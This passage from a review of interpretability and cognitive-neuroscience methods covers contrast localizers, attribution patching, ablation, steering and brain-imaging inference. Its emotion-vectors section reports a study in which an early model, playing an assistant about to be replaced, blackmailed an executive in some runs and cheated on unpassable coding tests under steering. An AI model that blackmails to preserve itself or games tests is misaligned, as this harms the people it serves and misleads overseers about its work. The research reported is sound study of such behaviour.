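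The team also tried two localizers for other abilities. One compares hard with easy arithmetic to find the brain's "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of difficult tasks. The other is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. It compares stories about a character's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, which require similar logic but no reasoning about beliefs. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for hard arithmetic, and only four did for false beliefs.

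In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated these two tests on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random 1% and the 1% with the lowest activity.

- **Top against random.** Removing the localized units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random ones, on any of three theory-of-mind tests or three mathematical ones. The localizer had therefore not found units on which these tasks especially depend.
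- **Top against least active.** Removing the least active units also lowered scores. On one mathematics test, it did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones.
- **One localizer against the other.** On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than removing the units from the theory-of-mind localizer.

The last result isn't a serious problem by itself, because the brain's multiple demand network takes part in many kinds of difficult task, so its counterpart in a model might well matter for false beliefs too. The first result is more serious, because units that are no more necessary than random ones can't be the basis of an ability. The result for the least active units may have a technical explanation. Activations can be negative, so a unit with a very low value may be far from zero, and setting it to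 zero would then change it a lot.

The failure may be partly due to the small number of examples. The theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories of each kind, and it selects the top 1% of units even if the model has no specialised ones, so many of the selected units could be chance matches.

The localizer also measures only how much a unit's activity differs between two conditions, and later layers may ignore that difference.

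### Ranking units by their effect

*Attribution patching* takes both quantities into account. For each unit, it calculates

score = (activity on the original problem − activity on an altered problem) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the unit's activity changes. Suppose unit P differs by 5 between the two problems and has a gradient of 0.01, while unit Q differs by 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.8. A contrast localizer ranks P first, but attribution patching, which multiplies the difference by the gradient, gives P a score of 0.05 and Q a score of 0.4. The score estimates the effect of patching the unit by assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, so researchers still need to check it with real interventions.

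Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* to run something close to a large-scale double dissociation. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, they found the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, then replaced the activity of those neurons while the model worked on each of the other 45 tasks.

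| Source of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9% within a domain and by 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning strongly influences the within-domain average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the within-domain fall is 19.1%.

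These results are much better evidence of specialisation than those from the localizers. Switching off each domain's neurons impaired that domain more than the others, so a difference in fragility between domains can't explain the pattern. The team also avoided circularity by choosing the neurons using one task and testing them on others. Without their language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. When they lost their physical-reasoning neurons instead, they still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

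The choice of contrast probably explains much of why removing language neurons spared reasoning here but wrecked everything in the earlier study. The earlier study compared sentences with non-words, which differ in almost everything that makes text readable. Han and colleagues instead compared sentences that differ in one cue, such as "know these" and "know this", which call for "men" and "man". Neurons that matter equally for reading both versions have similar activity on both, so they get low scores. The method therefore tends to miss general-purpose neurons, which makes a model look more neatly divided than it may be.

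The divisions are also incomplete. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% if they were in different domains. But two random sets of this size would overlap by no more than about 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, and the neurons might be responding to that. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, an old model that can't solve the reasoning problems, separates language from everything else but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the finer divisions depend on solving the problems. But a model that is guessing has little correct performance to attribute to any neuron, so the scores may just be noisy. Their direct controls for similarity of meaning, which left part of the overlap unexplained,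 are more convincing.

Units within a broad domain may also have narrower specialisations. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues ran localizers for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, share units.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of images, sound and text, trained so that units with similar responses lie close together, as they do in the cortex. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces reduced the identification of faces almost to zero but left bodies, scenes and objects largely unaffected. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects had almost no effect on identifying faces. Turning up 15% of the face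 units made the model label nearly every picture as containing a face. A double dissociation would also require that suppressing the scene units, for example, impairs the recognition of scenes, because otherwise those units might not matter much for anything.

### Emotion vectors

The best-known steering experiments of 2026 concern emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

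The team first checked what made the vectors active. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the team raised the dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

Then they steered the model with the vectors in three kinds of situation:

- **Preferences.** The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, some appealing and some repugnant. Adding a pleasant emotion while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.
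- **Blackmail.** The model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. (The released model rarely blackmails anyone.)
- **Cheating.** The model faced programming tasks whose tests could not all be passed honestly. Again, "desperate" increased cheating and "calm" reduced it.

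The experiments show that the vectors can influence behaviour, but not that blackmail depends specifically on desperation. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector also increased blackmail, as did reducing the "nervous" vector. The desperation vector also increased cheating, so its effect isn't specific to blackmail.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. The company declines to conclude that the model feels anything, or that it has emotions in the way a human does. It also reports that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, and don't keep a lasting record of the model's own state. The "desperate" vector was active both when the model read the executive's pleading emails and when it decided to blackmail him, so the vector's activity alone doesn't show whose desperation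 it reflects.

This matters for Anthropic's suggestion of monitoring the vectors for early warning of misbehaviour. Steering shows that more desperation leads to more blackmail, but a monitor's usefulness also depends on how selective the vector is for misbehaviour, which steering doesn't measure.

Other researchers questioned this interpretation in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which tests whether the vectors represent emotions or only the vocabulary that goes with them. Anthropic's story writer was forbidden to use the emotion word or its synonyms, but a story about a desperate man still mentions arrest, unemployment and divorce. Averages of static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near, were enough to decode emotions in new topics. Removing every text that named the emotion lowered the score by only about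 one point. Decoding of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything more than a vocabulary of emotion.

That criticism applies to the decoding, not the steering. A vector for desperate vocabulary could still affect behaviour by making the model write, and therefore act, like a desperate character. Two of Anthropic's findings count against the idea that the vectors represent only vocabulary. The Tylenol prompts differed only in a number, and adding the "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, with no emotional language.

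*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that an emotion in animals and people reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors have been shown only to alter its output. The paper also contrasts the consistent pattern for each emotion in Claude with the variable patterns that neuroscientists find in people. Some of that consistency may come from the method, which averages over many stories and so yields one vector per emotion word however much the stories differ.

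Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying four proposed conditions for saying that a model represents something: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use. Steering is good evidence of use, but only in a weak sense, because it doesn't show the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act typical of emotion. Coherence has partial support, since similar emotions have similar vectors. Accuracy has no clear meaning here, because fear can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false in the way a belief can.

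### Matching the claim to the experiment

Disagreements like these often arise because one experiment seems to support several claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

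| Rung | Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Compare activity when the model refuses and when it complies | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Change the activity and count refusals | Changing this activity alters refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the change works on new prompts |
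| Counterfactual | Find the change that would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt | This change would have produced a refusal in this case | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

A feature's label is on the first rung because it predicts which texts activate the feature. Ablation, steering and patching are on the second. Steering identifies what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle", but it takes more evidence to show that the model represents a concept such as honesty. A vector that makes a model more honest may mix several concepts, or may work through a shortcut that the model never uses without steering. Evidence that the vector works on very different prompts and affects little besides honesty would support the stronger claim.

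Patching has a similar limit. If inserting activity into a set of units changes the answer, those units are enough to shift the output while the rest of the model runs as usual. They may not be necessary, because another route could produce the same answer, and other units may also be able to change it. Researchers can learn more by patching in both directions. Inserting activity from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that activity is sufficient, and inserting activity from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original activity is necessary.

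Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the third rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. This is easier to test in a model than in a stroke patient, because nobody can undo the stroke. In a model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a unit and compare the answers. The researcher still has to choose how to remove the unit. Setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt may give different results, and none of these is obviously the right comparison.

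In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. For example, some papers used causal verbs to describe a probe's success, and others moved from "a circuit" to "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute this mostly to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

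Even a modest claim about an intervention may not hold under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that failed when someone paraphrased the question, and a circuit that was unreliable on inputs unlike those used to find it.

### Backup components and unnatural states

An ablation can underestimate a unit's importance if another component compensates for the loss. Suppose unit A normally adds 6 points to the score of the right answer and unit B adds 1. When A is removed, B's contribution rises to 5. The total falls from 7 to 5, so A appears to contribute 2 points instead of 6. If B compensated fully, A would appear to do nothing. Wang and colleagues found partial compensation in the circuit that picks "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. When they removed the attention heads that usually supply the name, other heads partly replaced them.

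Brains compensate too. Han and colleagues mention people who had a whole hemisphere removed early in life and still developed near-normal abilities. A brain has years to reorganise, but a model's backup components can take over within a single run, without further training. Removing several units together can expose a backup, but a researcher can't try every combination, since 131,072 units form about 8.6 billion pairs.

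Interventions can also overestimate a unit's importance by pushing the model into a state it never normally reaches. If a unit's activity normally stays between 8 and 10, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they have never received, and the resulting errors may be poor evidence of the unit's usual role. Setting the unit to its average isn't always safer, because a unit that is always at either 0 or 10 can average 5, a value it never takes. Patching uses real values, but it may combine values that never occur together.

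Steering carries the same risk at high strengths. Adding Anthropic's "angry" vector at moderate strength made blackmail more common, but at high strength it made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters. Effects at the extremes may reflect a disrupted model more than the normal role of anger or calm, so researchers should report results for strengths within the range that activity along the vector reaches without steering, and compare them with results for random vectors of the same size.

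Repeating an ablation with different replacement values also helps. Han and colleagues got similar results whether they set neurons to zero, to their average or to their values on the altered problem. If the results were an artefact of one unnatural state, they would probably not have appeared in all three cases.

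## Can recordings decide between rival theories of a cognitive process?

Researchers can't switch off parts of a healthy person's brain as freely as they can ablate units in a model, so they test theories of human thought mostly with behaviour and recordings. The psychologist Max Coltheart doubts that recordings contribute much. His critics reply that recordings can favour one theory over another if the theories predict different patterns of activity.

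### Coltheart's objection

The philosopher Martin Davies sets out Coltheart's 2006 argument that brain data can't test theories in cognitive psychology. According to the argument, these theories describe representations and algorithms but not the brain, so they make no predictions about it.

In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart accepts that researchers can derive predictions about brain activity from a cognitive theory by adding a claim that links the theory to the brain. For example, the theory that people feel distress when they sell their possessions predicts insula activity only if researchers add the claim that distress activates the insula. How well the recordings test the theory then depends on how well supported that claim is.

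Coltheart also warns against the "consistency fallacy", which is treating data as support for a theory just because they are consistent with it. He holds that data support a theory only if the experiment could have produced a result that contradicted it. In 2006 he had set a stricter standard, that one theory should predict a pattern of activity and its rival should predict that the pattern won't occur.

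The warning is sound. Data favour one theory over another only if that theory makes them more probable, as in Machery's comparison of two processes. But both of Coltheart's requirements are too strict. Suppose theory A gives each of two results a 50% chance, while theory B rules out the second. If the second result occurs, it refutes B and so favours A, although neither result could have refuted A. The theories don't have to make opposite predictions either. A result with a probability of 0.9 under one theory and 0.3 under the other favours the first by a factor of 3.

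Henson (2006), in *What Has (Neuro)Psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?*, replied that behavioural data don't meet Coltheart's standard cleanly either. Coltheart had listed findings about reading aloud that he thought ruled out the theory that people convert spelling into sound in parallel. Henson cited a computer simulation that converts spelling in parallel and still reproduces one of those findings.

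### Henson's method

Henson starts with two theories that disagree about whether two tasks involve the same processes. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the theory that they involve different processes. The researcher doesn't need to know what any region does, so low selectivity isn't a problem. But the method assumes that, within one experiment, a given process uses the same regions in every condition.

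One example is recognition memory. People sometimes remember the occasion on which they saw a word, and sometimes just know that they have seen it. According to single-process theories, the two experiences differ only in the strength of the memory. Dual-process theories attribute them to different processes, such as recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found that the posterior cingulate was more active for words people remembered seeing, while a region in the right frontal lobe was more active for words they just knew they had seen.

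Invented signal strengths show why this pattern is a problem for a single process:

| | New words | Known words | Remembered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior cingulate | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Right frontal region | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two regions aren't both most active for remembered words, as they would be if stronger memories simply raised activity in both. The frontal signal also doesn't fall below its level for new words, so a single process isn't exciting one region and suppressing the other. Henson therefore asks for a statistical interaction between regions and conditions, and for activity in both regions to change in the same direction relative to a baseline.

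The result seemed to favour dual-process theories, but the team then considered a third explanation, that people may check their memory more carefully when a word seems familiar but no details come to mind. In a second experiment, volunteers also rated their confidence. The right frontal region was most active for uncertain answers, whether the word was old or new, so its activity seemed to reflect checking rather than a type of memory. A single scale of memory strength, plus a checking process for borderline cases, could explain both experiments, so Henson's result no longer favoured two kinds of memory. He cites later studies that do.

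The method is also asymmetrical, as *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out. Any qualitative difference in brain activity supports the theory that the tasks use different processes, and a brain scan offers many places to find one. The theory that they use the same processes gains support only when researchers find no difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one. Tasks may also differ in what people are thinking about, or in how often they answer "yes", without using different processes.

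The same review considers comparing deduction with induction a good use of the method. Some theories explain both kinds of reasoning with one set of processes, while others propose a quick, associative process and a slower, analytic one that contribute in different proportions to each kind. Four studies compared the two, three of them using the same arguments and changing only the question. All four found different patterns of activity for deduction and induction. Three of the four found more activity in the left frontal cortex for induction. The locations differed slightly between studies, but that doesn't matter for Henson's method.

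Other researchers tried to decide between theories of reasoning by checking which hemisphere was more active. They expected more activity in the left hemisphere if people reason with sentence-like rules, and in the right if they picture the situation. Many studies found activity in both. According to the review, supporters of either theory probably would not have given it up over such a result. Neither theory implies much about hemispheres, so Coltheart's objection holds here.

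### Emotion and rules in moral judgement

Greene's studies of moral dilemmas are a harder case. Del Pinal and Nathan describe two theories of why most people would hit the switch but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge. In both theories, people follow a rule to save as many lives as possible, but something blocks this rule on the footbridge. In the rule theory, the obstacle is a second rule against using a person as a means, while in the emotion theory it is a feeling such as fear, distress or disgust.

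In 2001, Greene's team found that "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma, produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, areas the team associated with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory. Del Pinal and Nathan think this favours the emotion theory, because the rule theory predicts extra activity during the footbridge dilemma in areas that apply rules, and the scans showed no such activity.

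That argument relies on a null result. The emotional activity fits both theories, since under the rule theory people can feel bad about the footbridge dilemma without the feeling affecting their decision. Henson's method can't decide between the theories either, because under both of them the two dilemmas can engage different processes. The conclusion depends on what the active regions do, which makes it a reverse inference.

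A 2004 study compared people's answers to personal moral dilemmas. Part of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people approved of the harmful act in a dilemma, which the researchers called a utilitarian judgement. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the researchers interpreted as conflict between emotion and deliberate reasoning. But a conflict between two rules would fit that result equally well.

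*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, by Quinlan and Cohen (2025), objects that Greene's team used people's answers to determine how they had reasoned. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this requires three assumptions: people use only utilitarian or emotional reasoning, a given kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the volunteers approve of an act, half may have used each kind of reasoning, or all of them may have answered at random.

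These conditions are stricter than necessary. Suppose 80% of approvals and 20% of refusals come from utilitarian reasoning. A comparison of approvals with refusals would still show 60% of the difference in brain activity between the two kinds of reasoning. So an answer can be useful evidence of a process even if it is fallible. But nobody has measured those percentages, and if they were close to each other, the comparison would show almost none of the difference.

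Quinlan and Cohen's other complaint, that the theory has been adjusted to fit unexpected results, is harder to answer. In 2001 Greene's team classed the posterior cingulate as an emotional region, but in 2004 activity there predicted utilitarian answers. The team responded that utilitarian judgement isn't wholly "cognitive". Neuroscientists now include the supposedly emotional regions in the default mode network, which is often active when people aren't doing a set task. One study found that activity in this network reflected how detailed people's thoughts were, not their emotional tone.

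Evidence from outside the scanner is stronger, because scans alone can't show whether an emotion drives a decision or only accompanies it. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approved of pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Some critics counted this against Greene, because they thought the damage included an area he had linked to utilitarian judgement. He replied that the damage had weakened the patients' emotional reactions. In another experiment, putting people in a good mood made them more willing to push. The damage may have impaired more than emotion, and a good mood may have other effects, but both findings are evidence about whether emotion affects the decision.

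### Why owners ask for more

Del Pinal and Nathan's second case is the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once we own them. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people who owned a mug asked a median price of $7.12 for it. Others chose between a mug and money, the same options the owners had, but valued the mug at only $3.12. Buyers offered $2.87.

One theory is that owners feel distress at the thought of losing the mug. Another is that owning something makes people pay more attention to its good features. In 2008, Knutson and colleagues scanned volunteers who were buying, selling and choosing goods such as iPods and digital cameras. They linked distress to the insula and attraction to the nucleus accumbens, a region whose activity predicts what people will buy.

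The right insula was more active when people looked at goods they might sell than at goods they might buy, and this activity was stronger in people with a larger endowment effect. The nucleus accumbens showed no such increase. Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that the data favour the distress theory. They point out that researchers can make this argument without locating a whole decision-making mechanism in the brain, as long as they find one component that only one of the theories needs.

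This experiment comes closer to Coltheart's standard than the moral one, because the attention theory led the team to expect an increase in the nucleus accumbens and the distress theory didn't. How strongly the result favours the distress theory depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. With some invented ones:

- Suppose the insula would show this increase 70% of the time if the distress theory is true, and 40% of the time if the attention theory is true, since the insula responds to many things and owners may feel some distress anyway. The ratio is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75.
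- Suppose the nucleus accumbens would show no increase 80% of the time under the distress theory and 40% of the time under the attention theory, since a scan can miss a real increase. The ratio is 2.

If the two results are independent, they favour the distress theory by a factor of 3.5, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to 78%. The calculation also assumes that one of the two theories is true. Del Pinal and Nathan mention others, including the idea that people ask high prices to avoid a bad deal, and worrying about a bad deal might activate the insula too. Some of the best evidence against the attention theory comes from other, behavioural experiments, in which owners did not rate their goods as more attractive than non-owners did.

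### Do language models use the same units for minds and meanings?

A theory about which units a language model uses makes direct predictions about those units, so Coltheart's first objection doesn't apply. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic understanding, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. For example, a driver stuck in traffic who says "Great, we'll be early" means the opposite. The *integration* hypothesis is that the two abilities share many of their mechanisms, as they seem to in the human brain, while the *specialization* hypothesis is that they use different ones.

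The team first compared the scores of 48 models on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics. The scores had a correlation of 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two general language tests did. This fits the integration hypothesis, but models that are more capable overall might simply do better on both tests.

The team then used localizers to look for theory-of-mind units. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 short items modelled on those from brain-imaging studies, in four sets:

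- **Latent beliefs.** A man's keys have been moved without his knowledge, and the model says where he will look. Control items include an out-of-date bus schedule.
- **Communicative intent.** The model labels a remark as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The contrast is between deceitful or ironic remarks and the other two kinds.
- **Game beliefs.** Two people divide some money. The model says what one of them believes or, in the control version, how much money that person ends up with.
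- **Moral intent.** Someone knowingly puts a friend in danger. In the control version, someone has an accident.

The team built eight localizers from these sets. Some pooled all the items of each kind, while stricter "conjunctive" ones required a unit to respond differently in every pairing of a target condition with a control condition. Each localizer selected at most 1% of a model's units. The team set these units to zero in 20 models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and retested each model. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of the units that distinguished least between the two kinds of item.

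The table gives the estimated fall in performance, averaged over all models and localizers. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.

| Effect of removing the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
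| Fall in pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra fall compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Fall in general language | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra fall in pragmatics compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The integration hypothesis predicts that removing the units should harm theory of mind and pragmatics, harm them more than removing control units would, and spare general language. The first four rows support it, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, but the effects are small. If the estimates are changes in log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, a model that scored 70% on theory of mind would fall to about 65% without its theory-of-mind units and to about 66% without the control units. Removing the control units, which the localizers rejected, therefore does roughly three quarters as much damage. This isn't so surprising,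 because a unit that responds equally to both kinds of story may still be needed to process them.

The last two rows are inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from no harm to general language to more harm than the estimate for theory of mind.

The answer also depends heavily on the localizer. Here is the extra damage compared with control units for each one:

| Localizer | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
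|---|---|---|
| Game beliefs | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) |
| Latent beliefs | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) |
| Latent beliefs, conjunctive | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) |
| All four sets | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) |
| Communicative intent | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) |
| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, conjunctive | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) |
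| Moral intent | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) |
| Communicative intent, conjunctive | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

Only the first three localizers support the hypothesis. Without the game-beliefs localizer, the average extra damage falls to about 0.01 for both abilities. That localizer was the only one whose units clearly mattered for general language (0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.64). The answers to its control questions are sums of money, and the team ranked units by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction. Some of the selected units may therefore be specialised for amounts of money and not for beliefs.

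The communicative intent localizer should have been the best one for pragmatics, since it targets irony and deceit. But removing the units it identified did no more harm than removing control units, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling. The localizer may have found units that prepare the answer words. The answer was always "deceitful" or "ironic" for target items and "literal" or "meaningless" for controls, and the team recorded activity just before the answer.

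As in Henson's memory experiments, there is a third explanation. Theory of mind and pragmatics may share units for tracking without sharing any that represent minds. Stories about false beliefs often involve objects that someone has moved, and conversations also require a reader to keep track of people and things. In 13 of the models, the team tested entity tracking, here the ability to keep track of which box holds which object. Removing the units identified by the latent-beliefs and game-beliefs localizers harmed entity tracking at least as much as it harmed theory of mind or pragmatics. Researchers could test this explanation by looking for units that matter for both theory of mind and pragmatics but not for entity tracking.

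### Explaining brain activity with a model's features

In 2026 two teams used features from language models to interpret brain scans. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) analysed scans of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences. They ran the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, averaged each sparse autoencoder feature over each sentence, and looked for a few features that predicted each voxel's response.

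The team was especially interested in voxels that responded reliably to sentences but whose responses earlier work couldn't explain by how difficult or abstract the sentences were. One group of 32 voxels responded more to sentences that activated features labelled "people", "emotions" and "pronouns". The team then searched for other voxels with the same profile. In the five people who had more than a few, 80% of these voxels lay in an area near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes where theory-of-mind localizers often find activity, compared with 23% of other well-predicted voxels.

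Lepori and colleagues don't claim that the voxels take part in theory of mind, because they had not run a theory-of-mind localizer on these volunteers. A voxel could respond to sentences about people without being involved in working out what those people think.

The interpretation also depends on the features' labels, which Lepori and colleagues wrote after reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly. If the feature labelled "people" responds to the style of news reports instead, the voxels it predicts may too. Any error in a feature's label carries over to the labels of those voxels, and accurate prediction can't reveal the error, because the label doesn't affect how well the feature predicts a voxel.

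One of their features shows how easily this could happen. It fires on the first token of any text. If its strength there is 60, its average is 6 over a sentence of 10 tokens and 5 over a sentence of 12, so the average depends on the sentence's length in tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens, so the average reflected how many rare words a sentence contained. Lepori and colleagues noticed this and labelled the feature "token count". Someone who looked only at the examples where the feature fires most strongly would have missed this pattern.

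In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured some of the labelling errors. They had GPT-4 sort thousands of features from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into types such as semantic and syntactic. Two human annotators checked a sample and changed the label of 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic. Reclassifying these features lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.285 to 0.274, so the errors hardly affect the finding that semantic features predict brain activity best.

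Errors in finer labels could matter more. Guo and colleagues divided the semantic features into five kinds, including social and spatial, and tested each kind in five brain regions. Earlier brain research had led them to expect significant results for ten of the 25 combinations. Seven were significant, including six of the expected ten. Such a close match would rarely happen by chance, which suggests that the labels contain real information. But the agreement can't validate every label, and the team acknowledges that using one language model to label another may introduce shared biases. It would also be circular to name a brain region after a "social" feature and later cite that region as evidence that the feature is social.

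### Do results about models bear on theories of human thought?

A model that closely resembled the brain would predict brain activity, but *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains that predicting brain activity doesn't show that a model resembles the brain. Inferring resemblance from prediction affirms the consequent, the same fallacy Poldrack found in reverse inference. For example, the success of models trained to predict the next word doesn't show that the brain also learns language by predicting words.

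Some of the predictive success is an artefact. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced several influential findings to the way researchers divided their data. Shuffling the data puts neighbouring moments of a recording into both the training set and the test set, so a model can score well just because brain activity changes slowly. In the recordings they examined, simple quantities such as word position and speech rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did. Guo and colleagues avoided the shuffling problem by testing on whole stories that they had left out of the training data.

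The match between models and brains seems weakest for social thought. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main themes in the brain responses that models explained poorly: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Further training of GPT-2 XL on these topics improved the match. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, in *From Language to Cognition*, found that a model's similarity to the brain's language network develops more in step with its knowledge of linguistic rules than with its ability to use language. These findings are a reason for caution about applying the theory-of-mind results to people, and Tsvilodub and colleagues say that their conclusions can't be directly translated into claims about how human-like a model's organisation is.

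Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, point out that a model of vision can be a good tool for predicting brain activity without being a good theory of how the brain computes, and that the second claim needs stronger evidence. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests treating language models somewhat as biologists treat laboratory animals, altering them to learn about another system. Findings in a model, like findings in an animal, still need checking in people.

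A result about a language model can bear directly on a theory of human thought if the theory makes a claim about learners in general. Suppose someone argues that people use the same mechanism for theory of mind and pragmatics because any system that learns both will save effort by using one mechanism for both. A language model that learned both but used separate units for each would be a counterexample. If the theory says only that human brains use one mechanism for both, perhaps because of how they evolved, the model wouldn't contradict it.

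## Can the categories of cognition be derived from activation data?

How selective a brain region looks depends partly on how researchers divide up cognition. Suppose a region helps people follow any sequence whose parts have to fit together, such as a sentence or a melody. In an invented database, 30% of the tasks involve language, 30% involve music and 40% involve neither. The region is active in 60% of the language tasks, 60% of the music tasks and 5% of the others.

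- For "language", the false-positive rate averages over the music tasks and the others. It is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05)/0.7 = 0.29, and the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.29, or 2.1. The figures for "music" are the same.
- For "following a structured sequence", the false-positive rate is 0.05 and the Bayes factor is 0.6/0.05, or 12.

Activity in the region is weak evidence for the two processes on the researchers' list and strong evidence for one that isn't on it. But the category "language or music" would also have a Bayes factor of 12, and "whatever activates this region" would be perfectly selective by definition. A new category must therefore also yield predictions about tasks that nobody used to define it, such as that the region will respond more to a dance routine than to the same steps in random order.

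The anterior insula may be a real case. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) lists studies that link it to pain, awareness of the body, noticing errors, sustained attention and the sounds of words. Chang and colleagues found in Neurosynth that nearly every kind of task activates it, but that its activity is most closely associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response. The region may therefore serve some basic part of goal-directed thought that all complex tasks need. If so, its selectivity for that process would be of little practical use, because the process would have a prior close to 1 in almost every task.

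### The Cognitive Atlas

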